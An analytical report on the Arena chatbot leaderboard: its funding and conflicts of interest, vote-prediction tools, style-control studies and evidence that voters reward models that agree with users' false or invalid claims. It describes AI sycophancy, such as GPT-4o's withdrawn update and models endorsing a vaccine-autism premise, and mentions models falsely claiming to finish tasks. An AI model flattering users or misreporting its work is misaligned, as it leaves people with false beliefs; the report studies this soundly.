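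OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The company attributed the problem to several training changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The Journal also tied the model's sycophancy to feedback collected inside the product, while Surge AI blames the pursuit of Arena rank. The Journal's sources support only a looser connection, in which the model's success with users encouraged engineers to keep relying on such feedback despite warnings from some colleagues.

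### Who pays Arena

Arena became a company in April 2025, and its finances now depend partly on the developers it ranks. It raised its first $100 million that May. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) reports a $600 million valuation, which Bloomberg attributed to unnamed sources. In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyzes a model's performance using feedback from Arena's visitors. Figures for later funding rounds come from the company's own announcements, including LMArena (2026) for the January round and, for the October round, reports in UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*.

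| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Latest annualized revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million, from unnamed sources | paid service not yet launched |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | over $30 million, in December 2025 |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million, in June 2026 |

(Annualized revenue is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so it can overstate what a fast-growing company actually earned.)

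In its January announcement, the company said that OpenAI, Google and xAI all used its evaluations to improve their models for real products and "user preferences." In June, Angelopoulos told The Next Web (2026) that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human judgments for post-training. So Arena now ranks models by what voters prefer and also sells developers information they can use to make models that voters prefer. Because Surge AI competes with Arena for customers, its criticism needs some discounting.

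Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, infers in *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises* that most of Arena's early revenue came from a small number of AI laboratories and large businesses. Its company report also ties Arena's growth to how actively laboratories test and release models. If so, Arena earns more when developers test more often. Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings that investors rely on.

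Arena can't simply sell a high rank, because visitors cast the votes, but it decides which models are paired in battles, how many private variants a developer may test, and what the default ranking adjusts for. It published a policy with no fixed limit on variants in the same month that it started selling evaluations. The policy suits its best customers, but the timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because Arena had defended private testing long before it had anything to sell.

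Arena also loses if people stop trusting the ranking. Its public site had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, by Sacra's count, and their conversations supply the data it sells. A ranking that everyone thought was rigged would also be worth little to developers. In 2025 Arena made style control the default, which hurt models that had gained from long answers. In 2026 it added an alignment ranking, which covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Voters can easily miss these faults in a quick comparison.

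### Predicting votes within an hour

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses past votes to predict a model's score within an hour. Before that, developers who wanted an Arena score for an unreleased model had to wait for people to vote on it.

Waiting for votes limited how many versions of a model a company could compare. By the earlier calculation, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points. Testing ten versions that precisely takes 30,000 votes, and testing a hundred takes 300,000, more than Arena collected in its first nine months. A prediction needs no new votes, so a developer could try a hundred versions before submitting one for public voting.

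Suppose the variants' true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. With perfect measurement, the best of ten would be about 31 points above the average variant and the best of a hundred about 50. Predictions are imperfect, so the gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation between predicted and true scores:

expected gain = correlation × 20 points × 2.51 (for the best of 100)

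A correlation of 0.6 gives 30 points, nearly as much as measuring ten variants perfectly. A fairly crude prediction can therefore replace a lot of real voting if it is practical to use many times.

The prediction would also reproduce the voters' biases. If people in past battles preferred answers that were confident or accepted a false premise, a good predictor of their choices should score such answers higher. As with private variants, a developer could select for the bias without noticing it.

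Large developers could already do much of this, since they train reward models on their own preference data. Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* notes that Arena has also released large sets of conversations and votes and run a public competition to predict people's choices. Sacra argues that such releases help developers learn how voters choose rather than what users need. It offers no case of a company doing this, but reward models learned to favor long answers in the same way. AutoEval probably matters most to smaller developers that cannot build a good predictor themselves. That would reduce the unfairness the Cohere team complained of, but it would also let more companies tune for votes.

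Live votes still determine the public rank, so a model that exploits an error in the predictor would score lower than predicted once people voted on it, while a model that exploits a weakness of the voters would still score well. Quick predictions could also help a developer that wants to improve accuracy, because it could check that a blunter or shorter style would lose few points before releasing it.

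### Two tasks and one score

Economists studied this kind of pressure long before chatbots. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them well. If the worker's pay depends on the measured task, the worker shifts effort to it from the other, even if the employer values the other more. In their best-known example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests do not measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a weaker bonus, or even a fixed wage, can produce better work.

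For a leaderboard, the two tasks might be improving the substance of answers and improving their appeal. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. A developer has ten weeks, and spends x of them on substance and y on appeal. Each extra week on a task helps less than the one before, which the square roots represent:

gain in score = 2√x + 2√y

gain for users = 4√x + √y

Voters notice only half of the improvement in substance, so it adds 2 points to the score although it is worth 4 to users. They also reward appeal at twice its value to users. Appeal still has some value here, since a clear layout makes an answer easier to use.

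The developer does best when the last hour spent on each task adds equally to its goal. This happens when x/y = (a/b)², where x and y are the hours spent on substance and appeal, and a and b are their multipliers. The multipliers are equal for the score, so the developer splits its time evenly. For users they are 4 and 1, so substance should get sixteen times as much work as appeal.

| What the developer maximizes | Weeks on substance | Weeks on appeal | Gain in score | Gain for users |
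|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | 9.4 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| The average of the two | 8 | 2 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Score | 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

In this example, a developer that chases the score leaves users about 14% worse off than they could have been, though they still gain from the model's improvement. A developer that gives the score and its users equal weight sacrifices only 2%. The harm therefore depends a lot on how much a company focuses on rank, so the difference between "a priority" and "the top priority" in accounts of OpenAI's memo matters.

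Users' gain also depends on what the appeal consists of. Suppose it is flattery that harms users, so that their gain is 4√x − √y. The votes don't change, so the ranking can look the same, and the score-maximizing developer still spends five weeks on each task. Users now gain 6.7, compared with 12.6 if the developer had ignored appeal.

The example assumes the tasks compete for the same weeks. But companies can hire more people, and some work, such as teaching a model to explain its reasoning clearly, may improve both. OpenAI kept developing its reasoning models while other employees worked on GPT-4o's popularity. The projects Altman delayed in December 2025 were mostly other products, so the memo is weak evidence that OpenAI took effort away from accuracy. But the Journal described a long-running dispute between managers who wanted more resources for ChatGPT and researchers who prioritized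 more capable models, which is closer to the conflict in the example.

A leaderboard also has no equivalent of Holmström and Milgrom's employer. Customers, investors and journalists all reward a high rank to some extent, but none of them can reduce that reward for everyone. Arena can, however, reduce the reward for a particular kind of appeal. If style control halved the voters' reward for appeal in the example, a developer that cared only about its score would switch to spending eight weeks on substance and two on appeal.

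### Customers who want something else

Anthropic's record is difficult to reconcile with the view that rank matters more than anything else, which implies that the developers that tune hardest for votes should be the most successful. Its models ranked well below their reputation on Arena in 2024, but by February 2026 they held the first three places in the website-building ranking, according to Arena (2026). The top model scored 1567, and the best model from another developer, OpenAI, scored 1473. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the Anthropic model would win about 63% of battles between the two.

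A plausible explanation for Anthropic's rank is that the company sells programming tools, and the skill its customers pay for also wins votes on websites. The rank alone does not show whether Anthropic tuned its models for these votes. Voters can open both websites and click the buttons, so a broken website is much harder to hide than a false statement in an essay. This makes xAI's alleged campaign less worrying than a similar campaign on the main text ranking would be, because a model trained to win votes on websites would have to learn to build ones that work, even if it also learned to make them look impressive.

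Some AI revenue has depended more on usefulness than on popularity. For *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a TIME article, Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders about the company's mistakes. According to a Chinese summary, 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models led rankings without becoming good enough products, and that ChatGPT's growth had distracted it from programmers and businesses. The summary puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65 billion in August 2026 and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. The rankings OpenAI led may not have been Arena's. One complaint was that OpenAI cared about whether models could solve problems in the laboratory and neglected practical matters, such as whether they could resume an interrupted task. Solving laboratory problems sounds more like tests with answer keys than like votes.

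In response to Anthropic's success, OpenAI planned to focus more on coding tools and business customers and less on the consumer market, CTech's *Code red* reported in 2026. Fidji Simo, who led its products, told employees that "we really have to nail productivity" and described the need to catch up as another code red, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. The code red a few months earlier had been about ChatGPT's everyday appeal. In terms of the example, customers who paid for working software had raised the return on substance.

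Consumers put less of this pressure on developers, because a person who asks for advice about a quarrel may never learn whether it was good, while a business can count how many programming tasks a model completes. Developers can also see what consumers like without consulting a leaderboard. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily use. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as "less effusively agreeable," many users complained about its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

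## Whether the adjusted ranking is a better one, 2026

Since May 2025, Arena's default ranking has excluded the estimated effect of length and formatting. This changed the order of the models but did not necessarily improve it. In 2024, the main evidence for style control was that it moved some models closer to the ranks their admirers expected. A stronger check is to compare the raw and adjusted rankings with tests that do not depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues did this in September 2026, using votes from Compar:IA, the French government's preference leaderboard.

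### The French votes

France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate run Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that the project began as a way to collect French text for training models. Visitors need no account, and many use the site in schools and universities. Compar:IA has published a Bradley–Terry ranking since November 2025, and Termignon and colleagues call the positions in it "indicative rather than definitive."

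Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, which adjusts its public ranking for length and formatting by default, so the study tested the platform's own choice. It used 137,293 French votes that picked a winner, and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 battles each. In 11% of these conversations, visitors kept chatting after voting. The researchers rebuilt the text as it stood when they voted, because a long reply written afterwards can't have influenced the vote.

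The researchers measured thirteen features of each answer, including length, five kinds of formatting, and several properties of the language. One was vocabulary variety, the number of different words in a passage divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, or 0.83. Long texts repeat more words, so they averaged this share over a sliding window of 50 words, which made it almost independent of length. None of the thirteen features measures whether an answer agreed with the user.

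Like LMSYS, they added these features to a Bradley–Terry model. They used the plain difference in each feature between two answers instead of the proportional difference, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with LMSYS's. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer.

| Feature | Fitted alone | Fitted with the other formatting features | Fitted with formatting, length and language |
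|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | not included | not included | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | not included | not included | +16.8% |

The last column means that extra bold text raises the chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50% to 52.6%, and more varied vocabulary raises it to 53.9%.

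### Why the estimates shrink

The estimates for formatting fall from left to right for the same reason that the coefficient for lists fell on Arena in 2024: these features tend to appear together. Suppose bold text and headers each add 0.10 to the log odds of winning, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. A regression that includes only bold text will credit it with its own effect and part of the effect of headers:

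estimate for bold text alone ≈ 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16

When the regression includes both bold text and headers, it can separate their effects using the battles in which one answer has more bold text and the other has more headers. If the two features always appeared together, the regression could estimate only their combined effect. The estimates in the last column are therefore better than those in the first, but they still depend on which features the researchers included.

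Differences between models also inflate the raw figures, as they did for tone on Arena. Leaving the models' identities out of the regression raised the estimate for bold text from 11.0% to 29.1% and for vocabulary variety from 16.8% to 32.3%.

The estimate for length is an average over short and long answers. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones. A ranking that applies one length coefficient to every battle will therefore tend to correct too little for length among short answers and too much among long ones.

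Vocabulary variety was the steadiest of the language measures. It kept most of its effect when the researchers left out capitalized words, a rough way of excluding names. But it is hard to say whether it is a matter of style, because an answer that covers more topics or uses precise technical terms will also use a wider range of words.

### Short and long conversations

About 89% of the votes came after a single question. In the regression that included only formatting, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% after a single question, but by 7.4% when the visitor had asked two or more. When the regression also included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety differed much less, at 16.2% and 13.7%, and that difference could be due to chance.

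The data don't show that people learn to be less swayed by formatting when they spend longer with two models, because visitors decide for themselves whether to continue. A voter who is persuaded by a neatly formatted first answer has no reason to ask a second question, so longer conversations may contain fewer such voters. People may also continue because of the kind of task they have. The number of questions doesn't measure attention, since someone who asks only one may read both answers closely.

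Another, less suspicious explanation is that headers and bold text may help voters find the main points when they have little else to go on. After several questions, voters have also seen how well each model follows instructions and handles corrections, so layout matters less. Zilinskas and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and note that the pattern remained when they allowed the effect of formatting to differ by subject.

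### How far the models moved

Adjusting for formatting barely changed the overall pattern of scores, with a correlation of 0.985 between the raw and adjusted scores. But many models had similar scores, so 36 of the 116 moved at least ten places in the ranking when the regression included all thirteen features.

The adjustment for length and formatting also moved models a long way on Compar:IA's live ranking, which visitors can view with or without it. The researchers recorded these positions on 27 July 2026.

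| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (OpenAI) | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 (Mistral) | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google) | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 15 | 27 |

The adjusted order will seem more plausible to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to be the best of these models, but that expectation can't also be used to test the method. The adjustment also left some odd results in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Flash both before and after the adjustment, even though it scores well above Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

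### Comparison with capability tests

If formatting misleads voters, removing its effect might bring the ranking closer to tests that formatting can't sway. The researchers compared seven such tests with three versions of the Compar:IA ranking: the raw one, one adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for all thirteen features. They used the votes they had collected, not the live ranking. The table gives the rank correlations.

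| Capability test | Models compared | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
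| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking closer to any of the seven. All seven correlations fell slightly, but each change was small enough to be chance. The seven results are not independent, because the comparisons share many of the same models and votes, so the 1 in 128 chance of all seven falling that would apply to independent results does not apply here.

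For the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.079 to +0.054. The adjustment for formatting could have made the ranking a slightly better or slightly worse guide to capability, but a large improvement is unlikely. The evidence against the full adjustment is a little stronger, though its interval, −0.199 to +0.005, still includes zero. Huang and colleagues also found almost no change on their small leaderboard, where the correlation between votes and benchmark progress across ten models was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

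These comparisons leave out the models for which the adjustment mattered most. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 was among the 38 models matched with the Epoch index, so the result can't show whether their large moves were corrections or mistakes.

The tests also measure something narrower than what visitors want. Someone who asks Compar:IA for career advice doesn't need a model that solves advanced mathematics. A ranking could become a better guide to which models give good advice without matching the test results more closely.

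Even a clear fall in the correlations would not prove that voters were right to reward formatting. The models with higher raw scores used more formatting. If the more capable models did too, voters who liked bold text for no good reason would push capable models up the ranking by accident. Removing the effect of bold text would then make the ranking agree less with the capability tests, even though it corrected a real bias.

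### Bias or quality

Style control removes a bias if formatting sways voters regardless of an answer's content. But if better answers tend to have a clearer structure, it takes away credit they earned. Both could be true of different answers, and ordinary votes are not enough to tell how common each case is.

In a blog post, Liu (2026) tried to separate the effects of style and ability using 140,000 Arena battles. If style only stands in for a model's ability, it should stop predicting the winner when two models are equally strong. Liu compared predictions from a model's overall win rate with predictions from the style of the answers, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. In battles between closely matched models, the win rate scored 0.53 and style scored 0.585. Liu concluded that formatting decides such battles.

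That conclusion is too strong. Liu had selected models with similar win rates, so the win rate could predict little, and a score of 0.585 leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Two equally strong models also don't answer every question equally well. If better answers also tend to be better organized, style will predict the winner even if it didn't cause the win.

Waiting time is a clearer case of the problem, since few people would call an answer better for being slow. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a preference leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggested that people take the wait as a sign of careful thinking, but acknowledged that factors missing from its regression could explain the pattern.

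Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. Yet such versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts. The same regression term removes a bias when the wait merely impressed the voter and penalizes the model when the extra reasoning produced a better answer.

Formatting can also depend on how a company connects to a model. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text while its rivals returned formatted answers, and chose not to instruct o3 to use formatting. Adjusting for formatting raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. The adjustment is easier to defend in this case, because an instruction might have been enough to change the formatting.

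Style control removes a reason for developers to add useless bold text, but if formatting helps people read, it also removes a reason to lay answers out clearly. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes. That would show readers how much a model's place depends on presentation, but it would also let each developer advertise whichever rank is higher, as Meta did with Maverick's raw score.

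### An experiment that could separate them

Zilinskas and colleagues call for the kind of randomized trial that LMSYS had hoped to run in 2024, in which voters see the same words with or without formatting. If the plain version won less often, the formatting itself would be influencing votes. If the two did equally well, formatted answers' advantage in ordinary votes would probably come from better content that happens to contain more bold text.

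This would take few votes by Arena's standards. If bold text raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, about 6,000 battles in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by a standard calculation.

Length and vocabulary are harder to test in a trial like this than bold type, which can be removed without changing any words. *RATE* (2024) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one attribute changed, and then measured how a reward model scored the results. The rewrites also made changes that the instructions had not asked for, and these affected the scores.

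*Worth the Wait?* (2026) comes close to such a test for timing. It compared stored answers that appeared all at once with answers that appeared gradually. The instant answers drew fewer votes, and the penalty was larger for long answers (48 percentage points) than for short ones (19 points, with a wide margin of error). This suggests that voters react strongly to how an answer arrives. But voters could reasonably dislike an answer of several hundred words that appears instantly, because it may look prepared in advance.

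Even if bold text affects votes, that would not settle whether the effect is a bias. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, by Schneider and colleagues, which found that cues such as headings and emphasis improved learning on average. Voters may therefore prefer formatted answers because they understand them better. To find out whether they do, an experiment would also have to test what readers understood from each version. For example, researchers could plant an error, as Wu and Aji did, and see whether bold text made people more or less likely to notice it.

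### Voters who become harder to please

A style's effect on votes may also change over time, as people get used to it. A November 2026 study by Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters rejected both answers more and more often. To separate changes in the voters from changes in the models, they kept only models whose versions stay fixed, such as dated releases and models that anyone can download, and dropped names like "gemini-pro" that can point to a new version without notice.

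Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. New voters don't fully explain the rise, because votes from the same network address, which LMSYS used to identify voters, became harsher by 1.9 percentage points a month. People who joined later were also harsher on their first vote. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts made little difference.

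Models improved greatly over the same period. The researchers estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6% of the time) as at the start (19.4%). The researchers attribute this to people judging an answer against what they have come to expect from AI in general, which makes an unchanged model seem to get worse. The data can't show whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely and noticed more faults.

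The study doesn't measure style, because the records contain no text from the answers, but its findings suggest how voters' reactions to a style might change over time. A voter rejects both answers when neither meets some standard, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose neat formatting makes an answer seem worth 6 out of 10 instead of 5. A voter who expects 5.5 will accept it, but a year later the same voter, now expecting 6.5, will reject it. If asked to choose, that voter would still pick it over a plain answer worth 5, so the formatting would keep winning votes even though it was no longer enough to satisfy the voter.

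The evidence on voters' choices is consistent with this. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when votes were few, but showed no trend in 2024. That share pools all model pairs, so a style could have lost its appeal in some pairs without changing the overall trend. Arena's estimate of the length coefficient is more direct evidence, and it hardly changed between August 2024 and April 2025. Voters were becoming harder to satisfy, but they do not seem to have become much less responsive to long answers.

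Harsher voters could still shrink a model's lead because LMSYS counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Suppose a model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 70% of votes pick one, its overall score is 61.7%, a lead of about 83 points. If that share falls to 56%, a drop about as large as the one in 2024, its score is 59.3% and its lead is 66 points. The lead shrinks by 17 points even though voters who pick a winner still prefer the model two-thirds of the time.

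Competition can erode a stylistic advantage faster than changing tastes can, because once every model has the trait, it wins no developer extra votes. But a developer that drops the trait falls behind in the raw ranking.

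## Why the adjustment leaves the reward for agreement in place, 2025 and 2026

Arena is known to adjust for four features, none of which measures whether an answer agreed with a mistaken claim in the user's prompt. Any votes a model wins this way therefore still count toward its score, even in the adjusted ranking.

### How a steady habit becomes part of the score

In a Bradley–Terry regression, a model's strength includes every reason it wins that the regression can't assign to something else. Suppose model A wrongly agrees with the user in a share p of its battles and model B in a share q, and that doing so adds δ to the log odds of winning. If s − t is A's lead from everything else, then approximately

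estimated lead of A over B = (s − t) + δ × (p − q)

Without a record of which answers wrongly agreed, the regression cannot separate the two parts, and the whole sum counts as strength.

For example, suppose two equally good models, whose answers always have the same length and formatting, meet in 1,000 battles. In 100 of these, the user has stated something mistaken, and one model always agrees with the mistake while the other always corrects it. Voters choose the agreeing answer in 62 of those 100 battles and split the other 900 evenly. The agreeable model wins 62 + 450 = 512 battles, or 51.2%, which gives it a lead of about 8 points. Style control removes none of this lead because the two models' answers never differ in length or formatting. Eight points is slightly more than the gap between first and second place on Arena's list of 22 November 2026.

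Real models differ less than the two in the example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to get them to endorse a dubious claim. The share of answers that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus to 47.88% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a gap of that size, the lead in the example would be about 4 points. An Anthropic model wrote the messages, which may have made the dubious claims easier for Claude models to spot. Google announced in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first across Arena's leaderboards. A model that often agrees wrongly can evidently rank high, but one case doesn't show that agreeing raised its rank.

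Comparing models' traits with their ranks does not solve the problem either. In *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, the blogger micjm (2026) had an automated rater compare answers from 3,000 battles on Agent Duel, a small preference leaderboard for coding agents. Among its 12 models, the more condescending ones tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.57, with a p-value of 0.052). Voters might like condescension or, as the blogger suggests, better models might be more condescending. The ranks of 12 models aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

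### Why agreement cannot be counted like headers

Adding a column for agreement would be easy. Li and colleagues wrote that style features could be "as simple or complicated as you want" and could even come from a language model that reads the answers. Deciding what to put in the column is harder. A header can be identified the same way in any conversation, but "yes, that's right" is a good answer to a user's claim about a date only if the date is correct.

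Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) formalize this distinction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They use A(x, y) to measure how strongly an answer y endorses the stance in a prompt x, whether or not the stance is true, and define a model's sycophancy as the average of A over prompts whose stance is false. A column containing only A would mix sycophancy with ordinary agreement.

Adding a column for agreement to the regression would erase a deserved lead in a second pair of models. Both correct false claims, but one also disputes sound ones. In 1,000 battles, 100 users make a sound claim, and 74 of them vote for the model that accepts it. The models split the other 900 battles evenly, so the better model leads by about 17 points. Because the models are level in battles where both agree with the user to the same degree, the regression would attribute the whole lead to agreement, and the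 adjusted ranking would show them tied.

If the votes included both pairs of models, the regression would estimate a single coefficient between the two effects. That coefficient would be wrong for both pairs, because the adjustment should remove the first pair's lead and keep the second's.

Tone is not a workable substitute for a measure of agreement. LMArena's definition of a "negative" tone includes being "mildly critical", so a model that corrects people will tend to sound negative. Its example of a "very negative" tone was the correct reply about Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge. In its "negative" example, a riddle about how many sisters Sally has, the model tells the user that saying Sally is a girl was unnecessary, then answers seven when the correct answer is one. Both corrections are rated as negative, although the first was justified and the second was pointless.

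Sycophancy can also sound neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic answer mentions various theories and calls the science "complex and still debated." It contains no praise or excitement for sentiment control to remove, yet it leaves a false belief in place.

### What developers may do instead

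Once style control reduces the reward for length, developers who want votes have more reason to work on other features that win them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this problem in reward models that rely on several superficial features. Correcting for one feature can shift training toward the others, and when the correction is for length, the most likely substitutes are sycophancy and expressed confidence. The paper is about reward models, though, and developers competing on Arena may have responded differently to the new default ranking.

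The earlier example of a developer with ten weeks to spend can show how much the substitution might matter. Let x be the weeks spent on substance, y on length and formatting, and z on making the model more agreeable. These numbers are again invented:

gain in score = 2√x + 2√y + √z

gain for users = 4√x + √y − √z

Suppose style control removes the reward for length and formatting completely.

| Ranking the developer aims for | Weeks on substance | Weeks on length and formatting | Weeks on agreeableness | Gain for users |
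|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| Adjusted | 8 | 0 | 2 | 9.9 |

The time spent on agreeableness nearly doubles, but users still gain slightly because most of the freed time goes to substance. If agreeableness harmed users a little more than twice as much as in this example, the adjustment would leave them worse off. The risk of substitution is therefore a reason to measure agreement, but it does not by itself show that style control was a mistake.

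### Agreement in Arena's votes

The size of the reward for agreement depends on how people vote when a user makes a claim. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues published the most direct test so far, using votes from Arena, Anthropic's crowd-worker data and Community Alignment, a collection in which people from five countries chose among four answers. They took up to 50,000 examples from each source and kept those in which the user claimed something. This left 12,759 comparisons from Arena, so at least a quarter of the Arena comparisons they sampled contained a claim.

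Their grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first listed the user's claims and labelled each one as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values or faith, or a personal experience that nobody else can check. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules combined the labels and ratings. An answer that failed to challenge a claim needing correction counted as inappropriate agreement, and one that strongly challenged a valid claim counted as inappropriate pushback.

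In Arena's votes, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable in 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 percentage points. The two were equally agreeable in the other 51.8%. The table breaks the margins down by type of claim.

| User's claim | Arena | Anthropic's crowd-workers | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
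| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often largest where agreement is appropriate. That describes the crowd-workers fairly well, but not Arena. Arena's largest margin in the table is for invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, where agreement is least appropriate.

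The 23.4-point margin may overstate voters' preference for sycophancy. It counts any difference on the seven-step scale, so a voter who prefers a gentle correction to a harsh one adds to it, though preferring tact is not sycophantic. The group of comparisons is also fairly small, since only 18.1% of the Arena comparisons touched on moral or interpersonal matters and only some of those involved invalid claims. The researchers left out groups of 100 or fewer, but even with just over 100 comparisons, the margin would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. The margin is also the largest of several noisy estimates, and the largest tends to be too high. But the margin for contested moral claims is nearly as large, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

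Counting only inappropriate agreement gives a much smaller result. In 10.9% of the Arena comparisons, only the winning answer agreed inappropriately, and in 8.8%, only the losing answer did. So when exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, it won about 55% of the time. The result in the earlier example of 1,000 battles depends heavily on which measure is right.

| Wins for the agreeing answer, out of 100 | Basis | Lead in Arena score |
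|---|---|---|
| 55 | All comparisons in which only one answer agreed inappropriately | 3 points |
| 62 | Invalid moral claims, with equally agreeable answers counted as even | 8 points |
| 73 | Invalid moral claims, if half the pairs were equally agreeable and are left out | 16 points |

The lowest figure covers every kind of claim, so it is the best guide to the main ranking. The higher figures may apply to a model that people consult mostly about their relationships.

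Voters reacted more strongly to inappropriate pushback. In 6.3% of Arena comparisons, only the losing answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, and in 2.2%, only the winning answer did. An answer that made this mistake when the other didn't therefore lost about 74% of the time. Voters were right to penalize the mistake, but when a model can't tell whether a claim is sound, agreeing wins more votes either way. It wins about 55% of the time against a correction if the claim is false, and about 74% against a challenge if the claim is true. A developer that only wanted votes would never have the model correct anyone in doubtful cases.

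These raw margins don't account for which models were competing or how long their answers were. When LMArena accounted for both, most of the apparent advantage of a cheerful tone disappeared. The preference for agreement might also shrink if strong models tend to be agreeable, but if strong models correct people more often, the raw margins understate that preference.

### How far to trust the grader

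The researchers compared the grader's judgments with people's. Three of them labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched the majority on 275, or 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader saw inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. On a further 99 examples, it matched the labels agreed by five experts 92 times. The labellers discussed their disagreements before finalizing the labels, so these figures don't show how often they would have agreed independently.

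Judging which of two answers is more agreeable is harder, and the main margins depend on that judgment. The researchers had two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade many of the same pairs from Arena and the crowd-workers. Any two of the three graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time, but all three found a positive margin in Arena's votes, between 8.6 and 10.2 points. If the graders' errors are mostly random, they would make the margin look smaller than it is, so the preference for agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of one grader.

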